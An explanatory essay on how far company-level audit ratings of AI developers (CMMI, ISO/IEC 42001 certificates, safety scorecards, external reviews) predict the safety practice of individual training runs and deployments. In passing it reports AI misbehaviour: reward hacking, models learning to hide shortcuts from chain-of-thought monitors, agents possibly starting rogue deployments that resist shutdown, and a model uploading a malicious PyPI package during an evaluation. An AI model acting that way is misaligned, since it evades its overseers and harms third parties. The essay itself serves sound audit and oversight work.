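# Whether organisation-level audit ratings of AI developers reflect the safety practices of individual projects

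## What is rated, and what counts as a project

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says its practice is not to train a model against its chain of thought, the reasoning text that the model writes before its answer. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) disclosed that a technical error had nevertheless exposed this text to the scoring code in about 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes used to train one model, Claude Mythos Preview.

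Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score, called a reward, for each attempt, or episode. Sometimes ordinary code computes the score, for instance by running a program the model wrote and checking the output. Sometimes a second language model, called a grader, reads the transcript and judges it. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers try to keep the chain of thought from affecting the score because they use it as evidence of what the model is doing. A model that takes a forbidden shortcut may mention it in its reasoning, where a monitor can catch it. If the reasoning affects the score, the model can learn to take the shortcut without mentioning it. Anthropic did not know how far the error had changed Mythos Preview's reasoning.

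An organisation-level rating is an outside body's judgement of a company's safety management as a whole, given as a level, grade, certificate or written conclusion. Customers, insurers and regulators mostly get these ratings, and rarely see individual training runs. The risk arises in individual projects, which are particular training runs, evaluation campaigns, internal deployments and public releases. Each project should apply the company's safeguards, the specific measures the company says it takes to limit a risk. How well a rating predicts what happens in a project depends first on what kind of rating it is.

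### Five kinds of outside judgement

Frontier developers, in the table, are companies whose general-purpose models stand within about a year of the best in existence.

| Kind of judgement | Who issues it | What the assessor examines | Use at frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maturity appraisal | Appraisers working to a published model, such as CMMI or the ISO/IEC 33000 family | How consistently the organisation carries out defined practices | No published case for safety management |
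| Management-system certificate | An accredited certification body | Whether procedures meet a standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 | In use |
| Public scorecard | A non-profit or research group | Published documents, test results, survey answers | In use |
| Review against the company's own safety framework | An assessor that the developer engages | Whether the developer's assessments were sound and support its conclusions | In use, mostly model by model |
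| Company-wide risk assessment | An independent research organisation | Internal models, monitoring and non-public information across the company | Piloted in 2026 |

Maturity appraisals come from software engineering. Carnegie Mellon University developed Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI) with industry and government, and many US government contracts for software require it. The CMMI Institute, part of the professional association ISACA, now runs the scheme. Its five levels are Initial, Managed, Defined, Quantitatively Managed and Optimizing. They range from each team working in its own way to the organisation using measurements of its processes to improve them. The appraised unit can be a project, a division or a whole organisation, so readers need to know which it was to interpret a level. Under the ISO/IEC 33000 family, which succeeded the SPICE standard, assessors give each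 process its own capability level, so they can record that a company is strong at configuration management and weak at risk management.

None of these schemes was designed for AI safety. CMMI has had optional practice areas for safety and security since version 2.0, but a high level for software engineering is not a rating of a developer's safety management. No frontier developer appears to have published a CMMI appraisal of its safety management. One may have been done privately, since CMMI results are published only with the organisation's approval, but what is known about outside scrutiny makes that unlikely. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, surveyed third-party assessment as of December 2025 and found that it concentrated on what models can do and tend to do, with comparatively little attention to risk governance or safety culture.

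Certificates, by contrast, already exist. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and internal reviews through which a company governs its AI work. Anthropic reports on its Transparency Hub that it has achieved the standard, and it describes its accredited certifications as independent validation of its risk frameworks. That description is generous, because a certifier checks that the company has a process for assessing AI risks and looks for signs that the process runs. The certifier does not have to repeat a dangerous-capability evaluation or decide whether a given model was safe to release. It also helps to read the scope statement first, because a certificate for a commercial product may leave out research systems.

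Outside groups can publish scorecards without a company's permission. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine developers on 37 indicators. The institute, a non-profit, collected public material and surveyed the companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts then assigned the grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Each company gets an overall grade, but some of the evidence concerns single models. For risk assessment, for example, the experts looked at each company's current flagship model. Models used only inside a company are harder to grade from outside, and the survey has three questions on internal deployments, compared with sixteen on whistleblowing policies.

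The next kind of judgement assesses a company against its own promises. Several large developers have published a safety framework, a document that names dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for them and describes the safeguards that apply once a model crosses one. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how the Forum's members bring in outsiders to check the work. An assessor may re-run an evaluation, examine whether it measures what the developer claims, or follow the argument from the results to the decision to deploy. The paper expressly excludes broader auditing and regulatory compliance, and the checks it describes apply to particular models, especially those near or past a threshold. Such a review therefore concerns one model, and it becomes a rating of the company only when somebody generalises from it. In one early example,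 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by the company's models. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four assurance levels, which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust against attempts to shut it down.

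METR calls the exercise "entity-based rather than model-specific", and of the five kinds it comes closest to examining a developer as a whole, but it produced no public grade. METR wrote a private report for each company, drew its public conclusion about the four together, and tried not to invite comparisons between them. A customer of one of the four can therefore learn a good deal about the industry from the public report, but not much about that supplier.

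### Where one project ends

Work at an AI developer has few natural boundaries like the site and contract of a building project. An auditor who wants a project list (the full list from which to draw a sample) therefore has to decide where each project begins and ends.

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at successive moments in training, and can put one to use before training has finished. According to Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, staff used the model internally in a pilot, and Anthropic changed the training process in response to what they saw, adding tasks that penalise the model for escalating its own privileges or for destructive clean-up. An auditor could count the training and the internal use as one project or as two. The choice matters for a safeguard such as "test a model before staff may use it", because the copy that passed the test may not be the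 copy that staff are using a month later.

A reinforcement-learning run is made up of multiple environments, each a set of tasks with its own scoring. The error in the Mythos Preview run affected three groups of environments: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. The run broke the rule if it is judged as a single unit, but if each group is judged separately, three groups broke the rule and the others complied. Both descriptions are accurate, but they would produce quite different compliance rates.

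Shared infrastructure causes the opposite problem by linking projects that look separate. The same error affected the training of two other models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so an auditor who recorded three independent lapses would be counting one fault three times. A training run that follows every rule can also carry the effects of an earlier run that did not, because models can learn from their predecessors' output. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts that previous models had written. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, raises the same point about OpenAI, where a later model may pick up reasoning habits from an earlier one whose training went wrong. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought and "RL" for reinforcement learning.)

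Evaluations can be hard to list as projects, often because people outside the developer run them. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers engaging outside assessors for specialist knowledge or extra staff. Anthropic runs its internal evaluations on its own infrastructure, whereas external evaluators access the model through its API, where eligible under settings that prevent content from being stored. This protects sensitive test material, but the developer may then have no record of what happened in the evaluation, and a project list compiled from its own systems can miss the evaluation entirely. Evaluations belong on the list because they can do harm directly. For example, Anthropic has described how Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, while repeatedly stating in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

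Even a public release is less clearly defined than it looks. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers also maintain preview builds for partners, versions adapted to particular customers, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. A release can also change while the model stays the same, when the company relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool.

No definition removes all of this, but a workable one for an audit is that a project is whatever a single approval can start or stop. Under that definition, the Mythos Preview work is two projects, a training run and an internal deployment, because letting staff use a model is a separate decision, whether or not anyone treated it as one. The three groups of environments are part of the training run. Components that several projects share, such as scoring code or a monitoring system, go on a separate list that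 records which projects depend on them, so that a fault in a shared component is counted only once.

### Design and operation

An auditor examining a project needs to assess both the design and the operation of each safeguard. The design is adequate if the safeguard would limit the risk when people follow it, and the operation is adequate if people did follow it throughout the period in question. Accountants already make this distinction when they report on service companies. In the SOC 2 reports that cloud providers give their customers, a Type 1 report covers the design of controls on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers their operation over several months.

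A safeguard can fail through poor design or poor operation alone. Suppose that a company tests every model for its ability to help make biological weapons, but the questions measure only general knowledge of microbiology. The company operates the safeguard perfectly, yet it is close to worthless. The Frontier Model Forum says that a review of methods should catch this sort of mismatch, but cannot catch errors that appear only when the test runs. An assessor who only reads documents will miss those failures of operation.

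The design of the chain-of-thought rule deserves some blame, although this looks like the reverse case, in which one piece of code broke a sensible rule. A prohibition with no means of detecting a breach depends on nobody making a mistake, and in a large training system somebody will. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI found similar exposures in its own training only after it built a system to detect them automatically and scanned past runs. Whether one blames design or operation therefore depends on whether one counts the rule alone as the safeguard, or the rule together with a check.

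Evidence about a safeguard's design is easily mistaken for evidence about its operation. Anthropic tested a key component of its training monitor on a set of realistic reward hacks, which are tricks that earn the score without doing the task as intended. The monitor flagged about 90% of them often enough to count as a severe issue. This is useful evidence that the monitor can work, but to know whether it worked in a particular run, an auditor also needs to know which episodes it covered and what staff did about the alarms. The mistake is especially likely with scorecards, because published policies mostly describe design. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges this problem, calling stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

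### From one project to the company, and back

Most writing on AI auditing is concerned with the risk of reasoning from a part to the whole. An auditor examines the flagship product, finds it well controlled, and concludes that the company is well controlled. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. They call the version that concerns projects "portfolio blindness", where the finding about the flagship may be true but a riskier internal model goes unexamined. They propose making the company the main level of analysis, with the auditor looking at models, computing hardware and governance together.

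That remedy is sound for learning about the company, but someone who uses it to learn about one training run risks the opposite mistake, the ecological fallacy, which is inferring something about a member of a group from a figure for the group. The sociologist W. S. Robinson gave the classic demonstration in 1950 with US census data. Foreign-born people were on average less literate than the native-born, yet states with more foreign-born residents had higher literacy because immigrants had tended to settle where literacy was already high.

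Suppose two developers each have 40 projects, and an auditor with unlimited time checks whether each project followed one safeguard.

| Invented figures: projects that followed the safeguard | Routine updates | Large training runs | All projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 30 of 30 | 6 of 10 | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Company B | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 32 of 40 (80%) |

Company A has the better record overall and would deserve the better rating if the rating were a simple compliance rate. But a reader who cares about a large training run should prefer Company B, where 90% of such runs followed the safeguard against 60% at Company A. There is no sampling error in the table and nobody has lied to the auditor. The company-wide figure is correct, and it is the wrong figure for the purpose. (Actual schemes combine project results by rules of their own, which can make the gap wider or narrower.)

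How well a company-level rating describes a single project depends on how much projects differ in the safeguard being rated. If every run must pass the same automatic check, and no team can switch it off, a finding about that check largely applies to each run. If each team applies the safeguard by hand, the company rating averages careful and careless teams, and a reader cannot tell from it which kind ran the project in question. However, a shared check can also spread failures. The scoring error at Anthropic affected three models, and a flaw in a shared check would let the same failure into every run at once.

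## How a rating is put together, and what it says about one project

People who compile a rating start with details, such as the test records of one training run or a paragraph in a published policy, and reduce them to a single level, grade or certificate. They leave out most of the details in the process. What a customer can still learn about one project depends on which details they left out and at what stage.

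### From project marks to a CMMI level

A CMMI appraisal starts with the choice of organisational unit, which can be as small as one project. Integrated System Diagnostics, an appraisal firm, once appraised a single project, a case management system for California's courts. When the unit is a division with dozens of projects, the level is based on a sample that CMMI Institute's system picks at random.

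The company also chooses what the appraisers will rate. It can aim for a maturity level, which covers a fixed set of topics, or pick its own topics, such as planning or risk management, and aim for a capability level in each. By CMMI Institute's definitions, a project at capability level 2 has a simple but complete set of practices and need not use the organisation's shared materials. At level 3, projects start from organisational standards and adapt them to their own work. Two projects in a level 2 company may therefore do the same job in quite different ways, so a reader can infer less about one from the other than at level 3.

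For each sampled project, the appraisal team reads documents, interviews staff and rates every practice in scope on a scale from "fully meets" to "does not meet". CMMI Institute's *CMMI Adoption Guidance* (2026) stresses that the CMMI model describes what to do and lets the organisation decide how. A project could therefore be rated "fully meets" for managing risk with a method that would never find a dangerous capability in an AI model.

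Some projects have not reached the stage at which a practice applies, and the team marks these "not yet". According to Ask the CMMI Appraiser (2025), a blog by a practising appraiser, the effect of this mark depends on how the other sampled projects scored and on what the team thinks it means for the organisation. The blog also warns that companies claim "not yet" too readily. They say they have not reached testing, when they should already have applied the practices for checking work to their plans and requirements. An AI developer could make the same mistake by saying a training run is at too early a stage for safety checks, when it should check before the run starts whether scoring code can read the chain of thought.

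The team now has a grid of marks, with a row for each practice and a column for each project, and has to turn it into one level. The rule for this is in the CMMI Institute's *CMMI Method Definition Document*, which the institute has sold at $350 for a year's access, so few people who receive a supplier's level will have read it. The handbook for the older method, SCAMPI, was free to read (CMU/SEI, 2001). Under that method, the team marks the practices, rates the goals that groups of practices serve, and then rates each process area.

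Under SCAMPI, the team rated the organisation on one practice at a time. If every sampled project had the same mark, the organisation got that mark. If the marks were a mix of "fully" and "largely implemented", it got "largely". If only some projects fell below "largely", the team used its judgement and could still choose "largely". A goal counted as met when every practice under it was rated "largely" or better and the remaining weaknesses did not seriously undermine the goal. An organisation could therefore still reach its level even if one project had ignored a practice altogether. CMMI Institute has since renamed the marks and revised the method, so the current rule may differ in detail, but the blog's account of "not yet" suggests that judgement still plays a part.

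CMMI Institute receives the marks for individual projects, but the public does not see them. The institute's *Sampled Project and Organizational Support Function Characterizations* requires appraisers to submit the marks for every sampled project, along with the strengths and weaknesses behind them. (A support function is a central team that serves many projects, such as the team that runs internal monitoring at an AI developer.) The institute complains there that many appraisers sent marks without the findings that explained them, and that some would not supply background when asked. Appraisers must also remove anything that breaches confidentiality. CMMI Institute's *Capability and Maturity Level Targets* says that the appraiser enters the organisation's ratings directly into the institute's online system and attaches the project marks as a file. The public directory lists the unit and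 its level.

CMMI now has a version for AI, the AI Maturity framework (AIM), which covers how organisations adopt and govern AI in their business. According to ISACA's *CMMI AIM will formally launch at Capability Creates Conference, 23-24 June 2026*, the institute piloted AIM at IBM Consulting, Infosys and Government Technical Services Corporation. A frontier developer could presumably seek an AIM level, but none of the three pilot organisations trains frontier models, and governing AI tools well in an office is quite different from conducting a training run safely.

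### Two companies that both score 90%

Suppose two companies have ten projects each, and every project should carry out the same 20 steps. At Company C, each project skips two steps, and no two projects skip the same one. At Company D, nine projects carry out all 20 steps and the tenth carries out none. Both companies have carried out 180 of 200 steps.

| Invented figures | Company C | Company D |
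|---|---|---|
| Steps carried out, average | 90% | 90% |
| Steps carried out, worst project | 90% | 0% |
| Projects that skipped any given step | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Projects that skipped at least one of three particular steps | 2 or 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Projects that skipped all three of those steps | None | 1 of 10 |

An appraiser who goes through the steps one at a time, as SCAMPI teams did, finds that for each of the 20 steps, nine projects at each company carried it out and one did not. A fixed rule that combines marks step by step must therefore give the two companies the same rating, however strict or lenient it is. The tenth project at Company D stands out only to someone who reads the grid project by project. The appraisal team can do that because it has the grid, but the customer sees only the level.

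Which company is safer depends on how the steps work together. Suppose three steps guard against the same accident: a test before staff use a model, a monitor while they use it, and a limit on what the model can access. If all three are needed to prevent it, Company C is worse, because two or three of its projects lack at least one step, compared with one project at Company D. If any one step is enough, only Company D has an exposed project, because one of its projects skips all three steps and no project at Company C skips more than two. Developers often describe their safeguards as layers that back each other up, and with safeguards of that kind, Company D's pattern is more dangerous.

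### What a certificate covers

For an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the certifier looks at a selection of records, talks to staff, and writes up each departure from the standard as a nonconformity, without any averaging. Under the general rules for certifiers, a major nonconformity is one that affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and the company must correct it before being certified. For a minor one, an acceptable plan to correct it is enough. The lapse in Company D's tenth project could count as either. If the auditor considers it an isolated lapse in a system that otherwise works, Company D gets the same certificate as a company with no lapses.

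The standard requires the company to decide which of its own activities the AI management system covers. The company must also write a statement of applicability, which goes through the standard's reference controls and justifies leaving any of them out. The certificate carries a short scope statement, and the certifier is not responsible for assessing work outside that scope, however risky.

The certification entry on Anthropic's Transparency Hub does not name the models, products or teams that the certificate covers. A reader cannot tell from the entry whether the certificate extends to the training of Mythos Preview or to its pilot use by staff. To find out, they would need the scope statement on the certificate and probably the statement of applicability too.

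The wording of a scope statement affects which projects an audit covers. An invented example is "The AI management system supporting the development and operation of the Example Assistant and the Example API." A training run for the model behind the assistant is probably in scope, because it is part of "development". A research model that only staff use is probably out of scope, even if it is more capable than anything the company sells, because it belongs to neither product. An evaluation campaign is in scope if it supports a release of the assistant, but may be out of scope if researchers ran it to learn about a future model.

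Even for a project in scope, the certificate concerns the company's process, not the project's result. A developer can also begin and finish a training run between two surveillance visits, since certificates normally last three years with one visit each year.

### Grades from documents and questionnaires

For its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence up to June 3 and arranged it in grading sheets for six domains, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Reviewers gave each company a letter grade in the domains that matched their expertise, and they could weigh the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades to score each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get the company's overall score. It used the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

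A company's openness about its work therefore counts as much as its testing for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic earned a B+ for information sharing and a C+ for risk assessment. Monitoring and control of models in internal use is one of four indicators in the existential safety domain. If one badly run internal deployment came to light and every reviewer lowered Anthropic's grade in that domain by a full letter, its overall score would fall from 2.66 to 2.49, still a C+.

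The letter grades are less precise than they look. Anthropic's score of 2.66 falls just short of the 2.7 needed for a B-. OpenAI's 2.28 is so close to the 2.3 needed for a C+ that the institute's report lists the company's grade as a C in its table of results and a C+ in the text.

The institute could not verify what companies told it and had to assume that official reports were truthful. It also concedes that poor practice is hard to tell from poor disclosure. xAI, for instance, fell from fourth place to seventh in an edition for which it returned no survey. The reviewers had other objections, including gaps in its published evaluations and reports that its Grok model had produced sexual images of children. But nobody outside xAI can say how much of the fall came from changes in its teams' practices.

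Some of the index's evidence concerns what companies do in practice. The reviewers compared the whistleblowing policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba with what had happened to people who spoke up, and judged that the record did not match the policy. OpenAI also disclosed in its survey answers that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". That disclosure is more useful to someone worried about internal deployment than OpenAI's C+ for risk assessment, but it appears only in the detail behind the grade.

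*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses only what companies promise. The researchers, working at SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risk management, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that took the best practice from each of its peers would have scored 54%.

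This rating is much easier to check than a panel's grade. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, Stelling and colleagues give the score, the passages they relied on and their reasoning, so a reader who disagrees can change the score. But the reader can trace the score only to a sentence in a policy, and the study lists among its limitations that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice.

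The study also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, which makes individual projects hard to audit. Even an auditor with complete access to a project's records could not mark such a commitment as kept or broken, because almost any conduct is compatible with it. A low score in this study is therefore a sign that an audit against the framework may establish little.

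The two assessments also differ on Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute's panel gave its safety framework a B-, drawing on indicators that SaferAI had developed, whereas SaferAI's own scorers gave it 34%. Anthropic rewrote the framework in February 2026, between the two assessments, so the two groups graded different texts. But the institute's reviewers criticised the new version for weakening the commitment to pause, so the rewrite hardly explains the higher grade. Most of the gap probably comes from how the two groups set their scales, and neither group examined any individual project.

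### What outsiders review under Anthropic's policy

When a framework promises outside checks, the details of the promise determine what a favourable result would mean. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4, effective July 8) commits the company to commission, about once a year, a third-party review of whether it kept to the policy's main procedural commitments. Under the policy, this review will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

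A reviewer working to that brief might check that Anthropic had published its Risk Reports on schedule and shown them to its board. These reports, due every three to six months, set out the dangers of the company's models and its reasons for going ahead with them. Full marks would mean that Anthropic had taken these steps, but not that the reports' conclusions were correct. An error like the one that exposed Mythos Preview's chain of thought to scoring code could still occur in a year when the company followed every procedure.

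The policy also describes a separate external review of substance, in which outsiders receive an almost unredacted Risk Report and publish their view of whether the evidence is sufficient, whether the reasoning is sound and where they disagree. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. This review is far more searching, but it is compulsory only when the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, can also ask for a review. In other cases, Anthropic says that it will work towards the practice. A claim that an outside party has reviewed Anthropic's compliance with its policy could therefore refer to either review, and readers need to know which one to judge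 what was checked.

Even the substantive review covers much more than a single project. A Risk Report covers, as of a given date, all publicly deployed models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those already covered. However, each report must also describe noteworthy cases where practice departed from the safeguards in the previous report. That requirement could reveal a lapse in a particular training run if someone at Anthropic has noticed it.

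### Assurance levels and the case for auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for grading the audit, in addition to grading the company. In January 2026 they considered level 1 the best existing practice and recommended it as a baseline for frontier AI. They set level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies and thought levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. The last column of the table is an inference from their descriptions.

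| Level | What the auditor works from | What could still escape the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly information that the company provides, mainly about particular systems | Facts that the company left out or got wrong, and projects it did not mention |
| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, a broader look at company-wide risk | Lapses in projects that the auditor did not examine, and concealment by a determined company |
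| 3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted, across the company's systems and processes | Careful deception |
| 4 | Enough to rule out materially significant deception | Mistakes that nobody at the company knows about |

The entry for level 4 may seem surprising, but the levels largely measure how much the auditor has to take on trust, and a company's account of its work can be false for reasons other than deception. Anthropic's staff could have answered every question about the Mythos Preview run honestly and still been wrong about the chain of thought. An auditor would have had to test the scoring code or search the training records for signs of exposure to find the error. An auditor who ran that search would have learned more about the run than a more suspicious auditor who did not.

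Brundage and colleagues recommend auditing the whole company to guard against abstraction errors, in which an auditor mistakes a part for the whole. An evaluation of one model may be flawless and still miss that thieves could copy the model, that another team runs a less restricted version of it, or that executives can overrule the safety staff. Brundage and colleagues accept that a single audit may focus narrowly, as long as other audits cover the rest.

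Their argument for examining the whole company is persuasive, because some facts, such as who has authority to stop a launch, exist only at that level. Records of how the company used its computing hardware might even reveal a training run missing from the project list. The argument is less persuasive as a reason to state every result at the company level, since readers may then wrongly infer the practices of individual projects from the company's result (the ecological fallacy). METR's company-wide pilot has this problem, and a level 4 audit would too.

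Audit findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks, and they want conclusions to expire when their assumptions no longer hold. Even at the highest assurance level, an audit does not cover projects that began after it.

### How closely a company rating can track its projects

There is a mathematical limit on how well any company rating can match the practice of individual projects, even if the audit is flawless. Suppose somebody could score every project at every developer on how well it followed its safeguards. The scores would vary because some companies are better than others on average and because projects within the same company differ. Let *s* be the share of the total variance that lies between companies.

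Now give each company a perfect rating, equal to the true average of its projects. Write a project's score as *X* = *C* + *P*, where *C* is the company's average and *P* is how far the project departs from it. Within each company the departures average out to zero, so *P* has no correlation with *C*. If the variance of *X* is 1, the variance of *C* is *s*, and so is the covariance of *C* and *X*. A correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations:

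correlation of *C* and *X* = *s* / (√*s* × 1) = √*s*

If 30% of the variation in project practice lies between companies, the true company averages correlate with project practice at √0.3, or 0.55. No other rating that gives every project in a company the same value can correlate more strongly, because it can't reflect *P*. An imperfect rating correlates less strongly. If its correlation with the true company averages is 0.7, its correlation with project practice is 0.7 × 0.55, or 0.38.

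Suppose you pick two companies at random, then one project from each, and bet that the better project comes from the company with the better rating. If company averages and individual projects' departures from those averages both follow bell curves, your chance of winning is as follows.

| Share of variation between companies (*s*) | Highest possible correlation (√*s*) | Chance that the better-rated company has the better project |
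|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 85% |

When *s* is 0.3, choosing by a perfect rating leads to the wrong project in nearly one case out of three. This is still useful, because a coin toss would be wrong half the time. In the extreme case of companies C and D, the averages are equal, so *s* is zero, and a rating based on the average does not help anyone avoid the project that did nothing.

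The limit applies to telling projects apart, and a rating can have other uses. If nearly all projects follow their safeguards, a reader who assumes that a given project did so will seldom be wrong, however low the correlation. But a customer with only one supplier is worse off than the table suggests, because all of that supplier's projects share one rating and it cannot help identify the weak ones.

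The value of *s* will vary by safeguard. It may be close to 1 for an automatic check that no team can switch off, and low for a step that each team does by hand. Moving from CMMI's level 2 to level 3 should raise *s*, to the extent that projects actually work from the common standard. An assessor can get past the limit only by giving different projects different values, for instance by rating large training runs separately from routine updates.

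Nobody appears to have published an estimate of *s* for AI developers. Estimating it would require marks for individual projects at several companies, all on the same scale. CMMI Institute already collects marks of roughly this kind for the organisations it appraises.

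## What other industries found when they compared ratings with practice

Researchers in software, environmental management and industrial safety have compared ratings with practice for decades. They have found benefits from mature processes and certified systems, but also bad practice at companies with good ratings. Such a mismatch can have three causes. The company's projects may differ, so an auditor can describe the sampled ones correctly and still be wrong about the rest. The company may be decoupled, meaning its formal procedures satisfy the auditor but its daily work does not follow them. Or the auditor may have measured something that has little to do with the risk. An auditor could distinguish these causes by returning unannounced.

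| Cause of the mismatch | The audited project on an ordinary day | Other projects | Would following the procedures limit the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real variation | As the auditor recorded it | Some better, some worse | Yes |
| Decoupling | Worse than the auditor recorded | Probably worse too | Yes, if people followed them |
| Measuring the wrong thing | As the auditor recorded it | Much the same | Not by much |

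Researchers can seldom make such a visit, so they mostly have to infer the cause from records and surveys. The evidence often fits more than one cause.

### Maturity levels and software defects

The most detailed evidence on maturity levels comes from software. Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000), in *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort*, studied 30 products of a large IT firm. Products the firm built at higher levels of the Capability Maturity Model (CMM, the forerunner of CMMI) were of higher quality. The more elaborate process took extra effort, but avoiding mistakes saved more, so these products took less time and effort overall. Harter, Slaughter and Krishnan (1998), in *The Life Cycle Effects of Software Process Improvement*, had earlier estimated that a 1% gain in quality cut development time by 0.45% and effort by 0.61%. They also found that quality rose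 with each round of process improvement, but by less each time. One level may therefore make less difference to quality near the top of the scale.

A company can reduce its total defects and still be left with the dangerous ones. Over nine years, Hewlett-Packard cut its defect density by a factor of six, but its critical and serious defects by a factor of only 2.5. Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter (2011) cite that case in *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects*, then test the question on 7,545 defects from one software developer. Over 20 years, the developer built a 7.7-million-line inventory system for a single customer and rose from CMM level 1 to level 5. The developer and the customer checked each other's defect records. A defect counted as severe if it crashed the system or stopped an important function from working.

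With each rise in level, the share of defects that were severe fell by about 3 percentage points among those found before the customer accepted the software, and by about 14 points among those found in use. The estimates for defects found before acceptance show that the improvement depended heavily on the kind of project.

| Kind of project | Severe share at level 1 | Severe share at level 5 |
|---|---|---|
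| More complex | 66% | 45% |
| Less complex | 61% | 60% |
| Large | 69% | 44% |
| Clear requirements | 64% | 47% |

The level made little difference to this share for small projects or for projects where the customer's requirements were unclear, although unclear requirements did not noticeably weaken the benefit for defects found in use. A customer therefore needs to know about the project, as well as the supplier's level, to estimate how much the level will help.

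The study supports the claim that an organisation's projects improve as its level rises, but it cannot show how much projects at the same level differed from one another. This greatly limits its use for judging single projects. Harter and colleagues scored each project by its organisation's average level while the project ran, so one that spent six months at level 2 and six at level 3 scored 2.5. Two projects that ran over the same period in the same organisation got the same score, however differently their teams worked.

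It is also a before-and-after comparison. Harter and colleagues found no significant effects of team experience, turnover or team size. But their equations contain no term for time, so if testing tools improved over the 20 years, the resulting gains would appear as an effect of maturity. The organisation did slip from level 3 to level 2 in the thirteenth year, and across the whole period the share of defects that were severe was higher when the level was lower, which eases this concern a little. The papers of 1998, 2000 and 2011 also seem to draw on the same division of the same company, so they amount to one closely studied case rather than three independent confirmations.

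Agrawal and Chari studied 37 projects from four organisations, all at level 5. They found that most of the factors earlier researchers had linked to effort, quality and development time mattered less in these projects. If that is right, a high level makes projects more alike, so an outsider can infer more about one of them from the rating. But they had no projects from lower levels to compare, and a real effect can easily go undetected in a sample of only 37.

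### Consistent ratings can still be wrong

A rating is of little use if it depends on chance errors in the appraisal. Jung and Goldenson (2002), in *The Internal Consistency of Key Process Areas in the Capability Maturity Model*, examined this for the Software Engineering Institute, which created the CMM. They used 676 appraisals from January 2000 to April 2002. In each, the appraisers had marked a set of process areas, such as project planning, as satisfied or not. Jung and Goldenson then calculated Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how strongly the marks go together:

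alpha = *N* × *r* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *r*)

Here *N* is the number of process areas and *r* is the average correlation between them. Alpha exceeded 0.9, the usual minimum for scores used in important decisions, for each of the three groups of process areas identified in the study. For the five areas the study covered at level 2, an alpha of 0.9 requires an average correlation of about 0.64.

This is good evidence that the marks reflect something in common, but weaker evidence that two appraisal teams would give the same organisation the same level, because nobody appraised the organisations twice. A team that forms a good impression on the first day and marks everything generously will also produce a high alpha. Jung and Goldenson say they studied reliability, not validity (whether the appraisal measures what it should), and they left systematic error out of the analysis. All 676 appraisals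 were also of a type that companies used for internal improvement, and companies have more reason to look good when a contract depends on the result.

The calculation also did not use marks for individual projects. If appraisers everywhere tended to see an organisation's best projects, their marks could be perfectly consistent and still too high for the other projects.

### What the US Defense Department saw in its own projects

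The US Defense Department could compare suppliers' CMMI levels with their work because it commissioned projects from suppliers who advertised those levels. *Improving the Integrity of the CMMI Product Suite* (Schaeffer, Osiecki and colleagues, 2007) reports that the department and its industry partners had observed suppliers working at lower levels than they had achieved in appraisals. Some suppliers did not use the appraised processes on new projects, or were slow to start using them. The contract management agency requested field data, which confirmed that claimed ratings did not match observed performance.

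The complaints involve all three causes of mismatch. Appraisers had sampled too little of the rated unit, so the rating could miss real variation. A supplier that stopped applying its processes after winning the contract looks like a case of decoupling, but the customer would see the same thing if a new team had never learned the processes. Levels 4 and 5 require an organisation to manage selected processes statistically, and some companies had picked just one subprocess to reach them. If that subprocess was irrelevant to the customer's project, the company could earn its high level honestly without any benefit to the customer.

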